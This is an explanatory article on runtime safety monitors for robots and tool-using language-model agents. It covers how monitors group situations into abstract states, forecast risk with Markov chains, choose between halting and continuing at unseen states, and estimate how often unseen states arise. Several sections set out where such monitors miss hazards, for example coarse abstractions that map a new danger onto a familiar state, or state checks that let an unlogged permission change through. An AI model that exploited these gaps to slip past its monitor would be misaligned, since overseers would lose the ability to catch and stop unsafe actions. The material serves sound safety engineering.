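# Halting or continuing when a deployed agent meets an abstract state absent from its training data

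## What a monitor does, and the choice it faces at an unseen state

A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside an autonomous system, tracks what it does and estimates the chance that it will end up somewhere unsafe. Engineers attach monitors to self-driving cars and robots, and now also to language models that act by calling tools such as a file system or an email account. Many of these monitors learn from records of earlier runs. Because the records are finite, a deployed system can reach a kind of situation that none of them contains. The designer has to decide in advance whether the system should then stop, or whether the monitor should ignore the unfamiliar situation and keep predicting from the rest of the run.

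### A robot, a stove and a log

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, also called ProbGuard, for agents built on language models. Its motivating example is a household robot whose user asks it to prepare dinner while the user answers the phone. The robot turns on the stove to boil water. While the water heats, the robot receives a second request, to fetch a package from the front porch, and leaves the kitchen. The safety requirement is that the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. No single step violates this requirement, but the danger grows the longer the robot is away.

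The robot is an *agent*, a system that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, which may be a neural network, a prompted language model or hand-written code. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, which here begins with the user's request and ends when dinner is served or the pot burns. An *unsafe state* is one that breaks a stated safety requirement, such as a lit stove that the robot left eleven minutes ago. A useful monitor has to raise the alarm before the robot reaches an unsafe state, while it can still turn back or someone can still switch the stove off.

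The *training log* is the set of recorded episodes from which engineers build the monitor. These episodes need not overlap with the data that trained the agent.

### Why monitors group situations

The robot's full situation includes its position to the millimetre, the temperature of the water and the exact time since it left the kitchen. Described in that much detail, hardly any situation occurs twice. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) report in *SMARLA* that this problem is large even in toy settings. They tested SMARLA, a monitor for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward signal), on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, getting an underpowered car up a hill, and driving on a three-lane highway.

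| Task | Episodes in the monitor's log | Concrete states | Abstract states | Concrete states per abstract state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2,200 | 424,962 | 1,659 | about 256 |
| Car on a hill | 2,200 | 247,035 | 13,171 | about 19 |
| Highway driving | 4,000 | 115,730 | 136 | about 851 |

The cart agent kept its pole upright for 193 steps on average, so its 2,200 episodes contain about 425,000 steps. That is almost exactly the number of concrete states, and the same calculation works for the other two tasks. Practically every logged step therefore seems to have been a distinct concrete state, as one would expect when positions and speeds vary continuously. A monitor that treated each state separately would have only one observation of each to learn from, and nearly every state it encountered in deployment would be new.

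Grouping situations deals with both problems. An *abstraction function* assigns each concrete situation to an *abstract state*, a group whose members the monitor treats as the same. SMARLA groups situations by the agent's own estimates of future reward, while ProbGuard uses yes-or-no facts that a domain expert picks. For the robot, these facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes. Three such facts give eight combinations. If the timer resets when the robot returns, it cannot be in the kitchen and away for ten minutes at once, which rules out two combinations and leaves six. The method of Wang and colleagues removes such impossible combinations.

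At each step the monitor works out the current abstract state, looks up or computes the probability that the episode will stay safe from there, and triggers an intervention if that probability falls below a threshold, say 0.9.

Language-model agents can be reduced to abstract states in the same way, even though the transcript that records their situation keeps growing. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with a few facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is inside a protected directory. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder rule, grouping moments by the agent's most recent type of activity, such as "search" or "edit". This rule reduced runs of tens to hundreds of steps, from twelve public datasets, to between 7 and 43 states per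 dataset.

Short lists like these may be incomplete. When Cho and colleagues fed in the logs of a coding agent bit by bit, new states kept appearing as the agent showed new kinds of behaviour. An *unseen state* is an abstract state that does not occur in the training log. A new concrete situation that fits a familiar group is not an unseen state. The monitor handles such situations all the time, and the groups exist so that it can.

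### Markov chains

Several monitors turn their log into a Markov chain, and calculations about unseen states often start from one. A Markov chain lists states and, for each state, the probability of every possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state.

Estimating the probabilities is mostly counting. In the household example from Wang and colleagues, the log contains 184 steps that start with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen. In 31 of them the stove is on at the next step, so the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or 16.85%. (Their method also adds a small constant to the counts, so that a possible move does not get probability zero merely because the log lacks it.)

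A monitor can compute longer forecasts from one-step probabilities by multiplying along each route and adding across routes. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) builds a chain for a language-model agent doing office and programming tasks, with five levels of risk from "safe" to "violated". In one step from "safe", the agent stays there with probability 54% and moves to "mild" with probability 32%. From "mild", it moves directly to "violated" with probability 13%. The two-step route from "safe" through "mild" to "violated" therefore has probability 0.32 × 0.13, or about 4%. The agent can't leave "violated", because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Adding the probabilities of all routes from "mild" that reach "violated" within five steps gives a 46.3% chance of a violation.

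The assumption that only the current state matters, called the Markov assumption, holds only roughly in practice. In the kitchen example, the abstract state "stove on, robot out, less than ten minutes" covers both a robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago, and the second is much more likely to break the requirement soon. History matters here because the abstract state omits the exact time. Finer time bands would fix most of this problem, but they would create more states with fewer observations in each. Wang and colleagues list this kind of mismatch as a threat to their results and note that their statistical guarantees do not cover it.

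Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. Their chain predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time from the current state alone, 81.6% with the previous state added, and 83.6% with the previous two, and a statistical test rejected the assumption. Yet using the previous state did not improve the monitor, at least for that agent and alarm threshold. It caught exactly the same share of violations, with the same rate of false alarms.

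A chain cannot forecast from a state it does not contain. If its states come from the log, it has no row of probabilities for an unseen state, so the monitor needs a separate rule for that case.

### The two policies and what each assumes

Zolfagharian and colleagues set out two such rules. Under the *halt policy*, the system stops when the agent enters an unseen state, because an unfamiliar state may hold an unknown hazard. Under the *continue policy*, the monitor ignores the unseen state and keeps predicting from the seen states of the same episode. The system's operators choose between these policies, which are separate from the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions. SMARLA's designers chose to continue because their test episodes contained few unseen states and the predictions were correct without them. They also list unseen abstract states as a threat to the validity of their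 results. That caution seems appropriate for a study of three simulated tasks.

Continuing assumes that the unseen state matters little for safety, an assumption Zolfagharian and colleagues state explicitly. Sometimes it is true. Suppose the logged episodes were all so short that the robot was never away for more than ten minutes with the stove off. If it then spends a quarter of an hour carrying groceries in from the car, that state is unseen but harmless, and ignoring it is correct. Now suppose instead that in every logged episode the robot stayed by the stove while it was on. Its first trip to the porch with the water heating is also an unseen state. The continue policy ignores it, so the monitor keeps basing its estimate on "stove on, robot in the kitchen", which was safe in the log, and raises no alarm in the kind of situation it was built to detect.

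Halting assumes that stopping is safe. Zolfagharian and colleagues leave this assumption implicit, though the policy makes no sense without it, and Baheri and Wei state it as a formal condition. Their system is a *shield*, a filter that lets through only the actions permitted in each abstract state. It always permits HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the episode. They assume that from every state that is not already unsafe, HALT leads with probability 1 to a safe state that the system never leaves. Baheri and Wei call a shield that permits only HALT "safe and useless". Its certified risk is exactly zero, but that result comes entirely from the assumption about HALT, not from the logged data.

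The assumption that halting is safe can fail in the kitchen example. If the robot stops on the porch, the stove keeps burning, and ten minutes later the system is in the state that the requirement forbids. Halting is safe there only if it includes cutting power to the stove or contacting a person in time, and the person in this example may be hard to reach because they are on the phone.

Neither assumption can be checked against the log when it is needed, because no logged episode passed through the unseen state. The log therefore contains no direct evidence of whether the state is dangerous or what happens if the agent stops there. Support for either assumption has to come from knowledge of the physical system, tests made for the purpose, or what happened at similar unseen states in the past.

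### Three things "never seen" can mean

An agent and its monitor usually have separate memories, and a state can be missing from either. People often overlook this when they say that an agent has met "something it has never seen".

An unseen state can be *new to the monitor's log but familiar to the agent*. The language model behind the household agent that Wang and colleagues tested learned from a very large body of text, which almost certainly includes many descriptions of people leaving a stove on to answer the door. Their monitor learned from 30 recorded episodes per task. If the robot never left a lit stove in those episodes, the trip to the porch is an unseen state for the monitor, and the halt policy interrupts the agent even though it may handle the trip well.

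The state can be *new to the agent's training but present in the monitor's log*. Engineers might repeatedly place the robot on the porch with the stove on to record what happens, although nothing in its training resembled that. SMARLA's figures imply something similar for concrete states. The cart agent trained for 70,000 steps, so it can have met at most about 70,000 concrete states, while the monitor's log contains 424,962. A log can also come from a different agent. Baheri and Wei built a shield from the logs of a scripted agent and then used it with language models. They can justify this because they record the action along with the state, and a file system responds to a delete command in the same way whoever issued it. The same justification doesn't apply to a plain chain like the one for the stove, because its probabilities reflect both the behaviour of the kitchen and the habits of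 the robot that produced the log, and a different robot has different habits.

In this second case, neither the halt policy nor the continue policy applies. The abstract state is on the list, so the monitor treats it as routine, even if the situation is far beyond the agent's abilities.

Or the state can be *new to both* the agent and the monitor. If the robot trained in one-room flats and the engineers recorded the log in one-room flats, then it has never been outside the kitchen with the stove on, so the agent has no practice with that state and the monitor has no data on it. The monitor can't distinguish this case from the first, which is a large part of why the choice is hard. It gives the same signal when a capable agent is in a state the log happens to lack and when the agent doesn't know what to do.

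Even an input's newness to the agent is a poor stand-in for error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this point with image classifiers, where a runtime monitor is meant to reject inputs that the network would get wrong. One network classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. It still got 80.4% right when the images were brightened by a factor of two, and 37.9% when they were brightened by a factor of four. A monitor that rejected every brightened image and accepted every ordinary one would discard many correct answers and still let through the 6.3% of ordinary images that the network got wrong. They conclude that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for that.

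Unseen states become more likely under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions that produced the training log and those of deployment. Moving the robot from a one-room flat to a house with a porch, for example, introduces new abstract states. But a shift can also change only how often known states occur, or what tends to follow them. If the user starts taking longer phone calls, the robot may spend more time away from a lit stove without ever entering a state that the log lacks. The monitor's probabilities are then out of date, and it can't detect this by checking for unseen states. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical agents, accordingly lists distribution shift as a separate signal to monitor, alongside gradual warnings such as repeated replanning and tasks that take longer than before.

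## Deciding what counts as an unseen state

Whether the household robot's first trip to the porch counts as an unseen state depends on the abstraction function. If the designers record whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, leaving the kitchen with the stove on produces a combination that may be missing from the log. If they record only whether the stove is on, the robot is in the same abstract state on the porch as beside the pot, so no rule for unseen states can apply. If they add the robot's exact position, even a step across the kitchen floor usually leads to an unseen state.

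Splitting groups into smaller ones can only make unseen states more common. A situation that matched no logged group still matches none after the split, and some situations that used to match no longer do. A claim that an agent rarely meets unseen states therefore means little unless readers know how coarse the groups are.

### Buckets of Q-values

SMARLA, the monitor of Zolfagharian and colleagues, groups situations by their Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will collect if it takes a particular action now, so each situation has one Q-value per available action. The designer picks a bucket width d. The monitor divides each Q-value by d and rounds up, and two concrete states s₁ and s₂ share an abstract state if the results agree for every action a:

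⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every a

The cart in the pole-balancing task has two actions, left and right. Suppose their Q-values are 1.23 and 0.87 in one state, and 1.31 and 0.93 in another.

| | Q-values | Buckets at d = 0.5 | Buckets at d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | (1.23, 0.87) | (3, 2) | (13, 9) |
| Second state | (1.31, 0.93) | (3, 2) | (14, 10) |

At d = 0.5, for example, 1.23 / 0.5 = 2.46 and 1.31 / 0.5 = 2.62, which both round up to 3. If the log contains only the first state, the second is familiar at d = 0.5 but unseen at d = 0.1, although the cart's physical state is the same in both cases.

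A state can be unseen even though its values are within 0.02 of a logged state's, because a bucket edge can fall between them. At d = 0.5, the values 1.49 and 1.51 fall into different buckets, while 1.01 and 1.49 share one. Reducing d moves the edges, so it can also group values that were separate before. For example, 0.45 and 0.55 are in different buckets at d = 0.5 but share one at d = 0.3. Reducing d splits the existing buckets without regrouping values across them only when the old width is a whole multiple of the new one.

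Zolfagharian and colleagues chose Q-values because an agent that assigns the same values to two states presumably does not distinguish between them. They found that grouping states by the agent's best action alone was too coarse. For the cart, it would leave two groups, "go left" and "go right". Any reasonable log contains both, so no state would ever count as unseen. They also considered grouping states by what tends to follow them, but that requires a model of the environment, which the builders of a monitor often lack.

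### Facts, tool calls and boxes

A designer can also describe each situation by a list of true-or-false facts, or predicates, as Wang and colleagues do in the stove example. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states. Before deployment, the designer can list these states, remove the impossible ones, compare the rest with the log, and decide what the robot should do in each potential unseen state. This works well for the robot's six combinations but is impractical for twenty facts, which give over a million. It doesn't work for Q-value buckets, because nobody can tell what situation (14, 10) stands for by looking at it.

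Wang and colleagues take their facts from the safety requirement. That keeps the list short, but it leaves out any hazard the requirement doesn't mention. Their monitor assigns the same state to a robot in a kitchen with the stove off whether or not gas is leaking.

The third kind of abstraction, from Cho and colleagues, keeps only the type of the agent's last tool call or message. It has one state for each type, plus a start state. Two searches in the same run belong to the same state, whatever came before them. An unseen state appears only when the agent does something of a type absent from the log, for instance after someone connects a new tool. The abstraction discards the call's arguments, so deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database are both "delete" unless the designer separates them. Baheri and Wei therefore require that either the action type or the predicates record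 every argument that matters for safety, such as the file path.

Monitors for neural networks used a related idea before these agent monitors existed. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) applied it to image classifiers, which must assign every image to a known class even when it shows something else. The method runs the trained network on its training images and records the outputs of a layer near the end. It then sorts each class's outputs into clusters and draws the smallest box around each cluster by recording every neuron's lowest and highest values in it.

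In their small example with two neurons, one class produces the outputs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). Its box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network assigns a new image to this class with the output (0.03, 0.35), the monitor accepts the answer. If the output is instead (0.06, 0.35), the monitor replaces the answer with "do not know".

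Here the data determine where the edges lie, whereas Q-value buckets form a fixed grid. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) gives a more general definition whose two settings are the number of boxes and the slack between each box and its data. More boxes or less slack generally makes the abstraction finer. But even a tight box includes places without data. In the example, the second class's box extends to the corner (0.30, 0.51), so the monitor would accept that combination even though no training image produced it.

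### Why very fine and very coarse settings both predict badly

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained SMARLA with many bucket widths on 70% of the logged episodes and measured accuracy on the other 30%. Within the range of widths that did best, they kept the one that gave accurate predictions earliest in an episode.

| Task | Widths with the best accuracy | Width chosen | Abstract states at that width |
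|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.11 | 1,659 |
| Car on a hill | 0.5 to 1,000 | 5 | 13,171 |
| Highway driving | 0.06 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 136 |

The width d has to be chosen separately for each task, because Q-values are in units of reward. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, they would also have to multiply d by ten to keep the same groups.

Accuracy fell on both sides of these ranges because of how SMARLA encodes episodes. It turns each episode into a row of zeros and ones, with one column per abstract state and a 1 for each state the episode has visited. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then learns which rows tend to end in a violation. Very wide buckets produce few columns, so safe and unsafe episodes have almost the same row. When the buckets are very narrow, there are many columns, and each contains a 1 in only a few episodes.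 Only 215 of the cart's 2,200 logged episodes are unsafe, so if a state occurs in just one of those 215, the forest has little evidence of whether it was related to the violation.

Recording how often an episode visits each state can recover some of what wide buckets lose. When Zolfagharian and colleagues tried this in the highway task, accuracy held up at coarser settings. But at widths of 0.9 and above, the predicted probability of a crash started above the alarm threshold and fell only as a safe episode went on, so the monitor would have raised an alarm at the start of safe drives.

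Dividing states too finely causes the same loss for language-model agents. Cho and colleagues compared their short lists of states with RPNI, a classical algorithm that merges two moments only when it has grounds to. On a coding agent's runs, RPNI produced 59,510 states and their own method produced 25. When they replayed new runs through both models, the small model could follow 99.9% of the steps and the large one 64.6%. The large model also predicted the next step less well than a baseline that ignores the current state and uses only the frequency of each type of step. RPNI was at a disadvantage here, since it needs examples of impossible runs to merge properly and it reached its two-minute time limit. Still, its predictions were poor because tens of thousands of states leave very few observations for each, a problem that also applies to SMARLA.

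Replay doesn't reveal the opposite mistake, which is making the abstraction too coarse. When Cho and colleagues recorded only who was speaking, which reduced the coding agent to two types of step, the model still followed almost every step of new runs. But in some datasets it became worse at telling failing runs from successful ones. They measured this by the probability that the model ranks a random failing run above a random successful one. In the four datasets where the coarse version had at most three types of step, the finer version raised that probability by 0.05 to 0.20. A designer who tunes an abstraction until unseen states become rare may be discarding information that the monitor needs.

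SMARLA's selection procedure avoids that problem by scoring predictions, but the episodes it uses for scoring come from the same log as the training episodes. A width can therefore score well and still put a dangerous situation that is missing from the log into the same abstract state as a logged one.

### Harmless novelty and hidden danger

An abstraction that is too fine raises alarms over novelty that doesn't matter. In Cho and colleagues' data, 16 of the coding agent's 25 states occurred only in failed runs, but all 16 were rare variants in how the software parsed tool output. One was labeled "user:tool:of", apparently because the software had taken a stray word for the name of a tool. If the log had lacked one of these labels, a monitor with a halt policy would have stopped the agent when the label appeared.

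If an abstraction is too coarse, it maps a new danger to a familiar state, so the danger triggers no alarm. False alarms annoy people, who then investigate them, but a new state mistaken for a familiar one gives them nothing to investigate until something goes wrong.

Henzinger and colleagues link each kind of problem with a box monitor to a cause. If the network's answer was right and its output lay just outside a box, the box is too tight and the designer can enlarge it. If the output lay far outside, the training data were insufficient. If it lay inside and the answer was wrong, the box is too coarse, and more and smaller boxes may help. They also note that an output outside every box certainly differs from everything in the training data, but an output inside a box may still come from something new.

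Q-value buckets allow a form of the second error that no choice of d reliably fixes. A neural network returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Suppose the highway agent never met a car driving towards it in its own lane. Its network still produces five Q-values, one per action, by extrapolating from the traffic it knows. Those values may well fall into the same buckets as those of an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. The physically new situation then counts as a seen state, so even a strict halt policy does not stop the agent.

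If equal Q-values mean that the agent perceives two situations as the same, then the monitor also can't detect a hazard that the agent fails to recognise. SMARLA partly remedies this by learning from how episodes ended. If many logged episodes crashed after passing through certain buckets, the forest associates those buckets with danger, however optimistic the agent's own estimates were. This can't help with a hazard that is in neither the agent's training nor the log.

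SMARLA's results give indirect evidence that Q-values can fall outside the range of total rewards possible in a task. The car on the hill loses 1 point per step for at most 200 steps and receives −200 if it crosses the left border, so its total should lie between roughly −400 and 0. If all Q-values lay in that range, a width of 1,000 would put every state into a single group and the monitor would have nothing to learn from. Yet Zolfagharian and colleagues list 1,000 as the upper end of the widths that worked best. Some of the network's Q-values were therefore apparently outside that range, even after 90,000 training steps on the task.

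A run can also go wrong without reaching an unseen state. The coding agent's failed runs were on average 29 steps longer than its successful ones, but they didn't visit more distinct states. They contained about twice as many loops, in which the agent typically edited and checked the same code repeatedly. A monitor that reacts only to unseen states would have missed most of what distinguished these failures. However, failing a task is different from breaking a safety requirement, and on one set of web tasks the successful runs looped more.

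### Unseen actions, unseen transitions and rarely seen states

So far "unseen" has referred to abstract states. A log can also lack an action or a transition between states, and a state can appear so rarely that the monitor has almost no data on it.

| Event | What the log lacks | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen state | The abstract state | The robot is out while the stove is on, which never happened before |
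| Unseen state-action pair | This action in this state | The robot wipes the stove while it is on, having only ever wiped it while it was off |
| Unseen transition | This move between two known states | A visitor turns on the stove while the robot is out |
| Rarely seen state | Enough visits for a reliable estimate | The robot was away for ten minutes with the stove on in a single episode |

The difference between a state and a state-action pair matters most for agents with powerful tools. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent in a simulated file system. The agent had to obtain confirmation before changing anything in the production directory. One route to harm starts with changing the permissions there before the confirmation arrives. The log contains many states without confirmation, since the agent often had to read several files to get it, but the agent never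 changed the permissions in any of them. A check for unseen states would therefore allow this first step. Such gaps are normal because a careful agent tries only a few of the actions available to it. Of the 96 state-action pairs in this environment, about 80% occurred fewer than ten times in the log.

Checking for an *unseen transition* can catch an abnormal run in which every state is familiar. Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real runs. A shuffled run contains no unseen state, so a check for unseen states would pass it. Their model, which lists the permitted moves between states, rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs. It also rejected 93% to 100% of runs in which they had swapped only two neighbouring steps. It did worse on runs with a deleted step, rejecting 61% to 98% depending on the dataset. SMARLA can't check transitions, because its rows of zeros and ones don't record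 the order in which an episode visited its states.

In a Markov chain, a transition that is possible but absent from the log still needs a probability. Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every permitted transition. For example, the log has 184 steps that start with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen. If three next states are permitted and one of them never occurred, its probability is 1/(184 + 3), or about 0.5%. If a state with three permitted next states was visited only once, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, which depends mostly on the added counts and very little on the logged data.

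The state with one visit is *rarely seen*. It is on the monitor's list, so neither policy applies, but its forecast is close to a guess. A statistical bound that Baheri and Wei use shows roughly how many visits a reliable forecast takes. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs with two possible outcomes each, and all the estimates must hold at once with 95% confidence. The bound still allows the estimated probability for a pair to be off by 64 percentage points after 10 visits, and by about 6 after 1,000. The bound is cautious, so the true error will usually be smaller. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes four times as much data.

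The designer therefore also has to choose how much data makes a state count as "seen". Baheri and Wei set a minimum number of visits and treat any pair with fewer as though they knew nothing about its probabilities. They fix that number before looking at the log, because choosing it afterwards would undermine the statistics. Wang and colleagues calculated that their strongest guarantee for household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 episodes per task. They used 30, and say they were testing whether the monitor is useful in practice, not certifying it.

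### Testing whether the abstraction leaves something out

To check whether an abstraction omits a fact that matters, Baheri and Wei propose testing the Markov assumption, which in their system means that the next state depends only on the current abstract state and the chosen action. If the abstraction omits such a fact, earlier states may contain information about it and so help predict the next state.

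For each state-action pair, the test groups the logged visits by the previous state. It then compares how well two models fit the data, one with the same next-state probabilities for every previous state and one with separate probabilities for each. The second model always fits at least as well because it is more flexible, so a *likelihood-ratio test* checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would be likely to produce.

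Suppose the robot continues its errand 200 times from the state "stove on, robot out, less than ten minutes". In 50 cases it had just left the kitchen, and none of these reached the ten-minute limit at the next step. In the other 150 it was already out, and 10 of these did. If the previous state made no difference, we would expect 2.5 and 7.5 such cases. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of the data when the previous state can matter and the likelihood when it can't, which is 5.9 here. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the assumption that the previous state makes no difference. The abstract state leaves out exactly how long the robot has been away.

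Baheri and Wei ran the test on every state-action pair (which they call a row) that had enough data, and corrected for the number of tests. In the file-system environment, the test did not reject the assumption for any of the 15 testable rows. They then deleted the predicate that records whether the agent has confirmation, and the test rejected the assumption for 4 of the 7 rows that were now testable. The test had therefore detected the defect they introduced. This defect matters because confirmation separates an authorised change from a harmful one.

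Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The test covers only rows with enough visits, so it can't examine unseen states, where a missing fact may do the most harm. It also looks back only one step, so it misses anything that depends on older history. Looking further back quickly leaves too little data. When Baheri and Wei sorted visits by the previous action as well as the previous state, the number of testable rows in a simulated grid world fell from 160 to zero. In the file system without the confirmation predicate, rejections fell from 4 to 2, even though the largest measured difference between the groups grew, because each group had become too small to show the defect clearly.

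A very crude abstraction can also pass because the test has nothing to compare. Suppose an abstraction has only two states, "safe" and "unsafe", and the agent can never leave "unsafe". Every visit to "safe" then has the same previous state, "safe", so the test can't reject the abstraction. The test also can't detect the gas leak if the leak has no effect on the stove, the robot's location or the timer. It checks only whether the abstract states predict one another, so an abstraction can pass even if it leaves out something that could cause harm.

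A rejection isn't always a reason to change the abstraction either. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain failed a similar test without apparent harm to their monitor, but a failure is more serious for a formal guarantee. Baheri and Wei show that leftover dependence on history can raise the certified risk by as much as Tη/2, where T is the number of steps in a task and η is the largest difference that history makes to the probabilities of the next state, summed over all possible next states. Without the confirmation predicate, they measured a difference of 0.18. In a ten-step task, that would add as much as 0.9 to a probability that can't exceed 1, and even this may be too low because the measurement covers only the histories in the log. Restoring the missing predicate is clearly the better option. Baheri and Wei advise designers who revise their predicates to certify the result on a separate log,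 since the guarantee doesn't cover an abstraction fitted to the same data that certifies it.

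## How often unseen states turn up

Once a designer has fixed the abstraction, the harm either policy does depends on how often the deployed agent reaches a state that the log lacks. If this happens in one run out of ten thousand, a halt policy loses almost no finished work. If it happens in one run out of three, a halt policy makes the agent close to useless, and a continue policy often leaves the monitor with part of the episode missing. The designer can estimate this frequency from the log, even though the log contains none of these states.

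### The Good-Turing estimate

The *missing mass* is the total probability of everything that a sample does not contain. The problem of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use such estimates to judge how many more genomes they must sequence to find most genetic variants.

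The Good-Turing estimate is based on the items that occur exactly once in a sample. Suppose someone draws 1,000 words at random from a library, and 120 of them occur only once in the sample. The estimated chance that the next word is new is then 120/1,000, or 12%. This is because each of those 120 words, and none of the other 880, would have been new if drawn after the rest of the sample, and the next draw should behave like any of the others.

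*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) contrasts Good-Turing with an older approach, begun by Laplace, that adds a constant to every count. Wang and colleagues use the older approach for their transition counts. Under it, the designer's choice of constant largely determines how much probability goes to anything missing from the log, whereas Good-Turing estimates that amount from the data.

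### From words to episodes

Unlike a word, which is a single item, an episode passes through many abstract states. In *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) estimate the expected number of new features in the next sample when each sample can show several features, as a genome shows several variants. For a monitor, a sample is an episode and a feature is an abstract state.

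The derivation again leaves out one item at a time, except that the item is now a whole episode. Here is an invented log of five episodes from the household robot:

| Episode | Abstract states the robot reached | States that no other episode contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stove off, in kitchen; stove on, in kitchen | None |
| 2 | Stove off, in kitchen; stove on, in kitchen; stove off, out | None |
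| 3 | Stove off, in kitchen; stove on, in kitchen; stove on, out | Stove on, out |
| 4 | Stove off, in kitchen; stove on, in kitchen; stove off, out; stove off, out for ten minutes | Stove off, out for ten minutes |
| 5 | Stove off, in kitchen; stove on, in kitchen; stove off, out | None |

If the engineers had built the monitor without episode 3, that episode would have contained one unseen state. Leaving out only episode 4 would also have given one, and leaving out any one of the other three would have given none. The average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.4 unseen states per left-out episode.

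In general, let n be the number of logged episodes and K₁ the number of states that occur in exactly one of them. Each of these K₁ states adds 1 to the count for its own episode and nothing to the others. The counts therefore sum to K₁, and their average is:

expected new states in the next episode ≈ K₁ / n

A state can belong to K₁ even if the agent spent hundreds of steps in it, as long as they were all in the same episode. The formula estimates how many new states to expect, but not which ones or whether they are dangerous. In the example, the only state still missing from the log is "stove on, out for ten minutes", which is the unsafe one.

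Suppose a larger log of 2,200 episodes has 660 states that each occur in only one episode. The estimate is 660/2,200, or 0.3 new states per episode. At most 30% of future episodes should contain a new state, because each such episode adds at least 1 to the count of new states.

The share of episodes with an unseen state could be much lower than 30% if new states cluster. If the 660 states all came from 220 episodes with three each, only 10% of episodes would have contained something new. A designer can calculate this share by counting the episodes that contain at least one state found in no other episode and dividing by n. This number is more useful for a halt policy because the agent stops at the first unseen state.

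### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate is slightly high on average, because it compares each left-out episode with the other n − 1 episodes, while a new episode would be compared with all n. Ayed and colleagues show that the expected excess is at most W/n, where W is the average number of distinct states in an episode. With 50 distinct states per episode and 2,200 episodes, the excess is at most about 0.02 new states.

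Chance has a larger effect on the estimate. Ayed and colleagues derive a confidence interval that needs only three counts from the log: the number of distinct states, the number that occur in exactly one episode, and the number that occur in exactly two. If the invented log has 1,659 distinct states, with 660 in one episode and 200 in two, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.42 new states per episode.

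This interval assumes that the states within an episode occur independently of one another, which is false for most agents. For example, a robot can't reach the state "out for ten minutes" without first passing through "out for five minutes". When states tend to appear together, the count varies more from one log to another, so the interval is probably too narrow. The estimate of 0.3 doesn't depend on this assumption, because expected counts can be added whether or not the states are related. However, it assumes that the episodes are independent of one another and resemble the next one, so it can be wrong once conditions change.

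A designer can avoid the assumption by splitting the log. In the example, the designer might list the states in 1,700 episodes and then count how many of the other 500 contain a state that isn't on the list. If 150 do, the estimated rate is 30%, with the usual margin of error for a proportion of plus or minus 4 percentage points. The rate should be slightly lower for the final monitor, which is built from all 2,200 episodes.

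Neither method reveals much about very rare states. A state that occurs in one episode out of 1,000 has an 11% chance of being absent from a log of 2,200 episodes. For a state that occurs in one episode out of 10,000, the chance is 80%. An estimate close to zero therefore means that new states will be infrequent, but a dangerous state could still be missing from the log. At 0.001 new states per episode, a service that runs 10,000 episodes a day would still meet about ten a day if nobody updated the list.

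### How quickly more data helps

A longer log lowers the rate of unseen states, but how quickly the rate falls depends on how many rare states there are. Ayed and colleagues simulated 100,000 possible features, where the j-th most common appears in a sample with probability 1/jˢ. A smaller s gives rare features a larger share of the total probability.

| Samples collected | New features in the next sample, s = 1 | New features in the next sample, s = 1.6 |
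|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.02 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 5.41 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 0.12 |

Twenty times as much data cut the rate by less than half in the first case and by about two thirds in the second. The rate can fall much faster in real data. In a sample of Yoruba genomes, the estimated number of new variants in the next genome fell from 88.3 after 20 genomes to 26.6 after 40. An engineer therefore can't assume that doubling the number of logged episodes will halve the rate of unseen states, and has to recompute K₁/n as the log grows.

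The same number can help decide when to stop collecting data. Ayed and colleagues propose stopping when the expected benefit of the new features in one more sample no longer exceeds the cost of that sample. If recording another episode costs €2 and adding a state to the list is worth €5, an episode expected to reveal 0.3 new states is worth €1.50, so recording should stop. Putting a price on a state is hard, especially when the missing states may include a danger such as a kitchen fire.

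### Why steps are not independent draws

Good-Turing can mislead when applied to individual steps. A log has far more steps than episodes, but successive steps resemble one another. If the robot records its state once a second and spends five minutes on the porch with the stove on, that single trip adds 300 steps in that state to the log, and counting by steps makes the state look thoroughly familiar.

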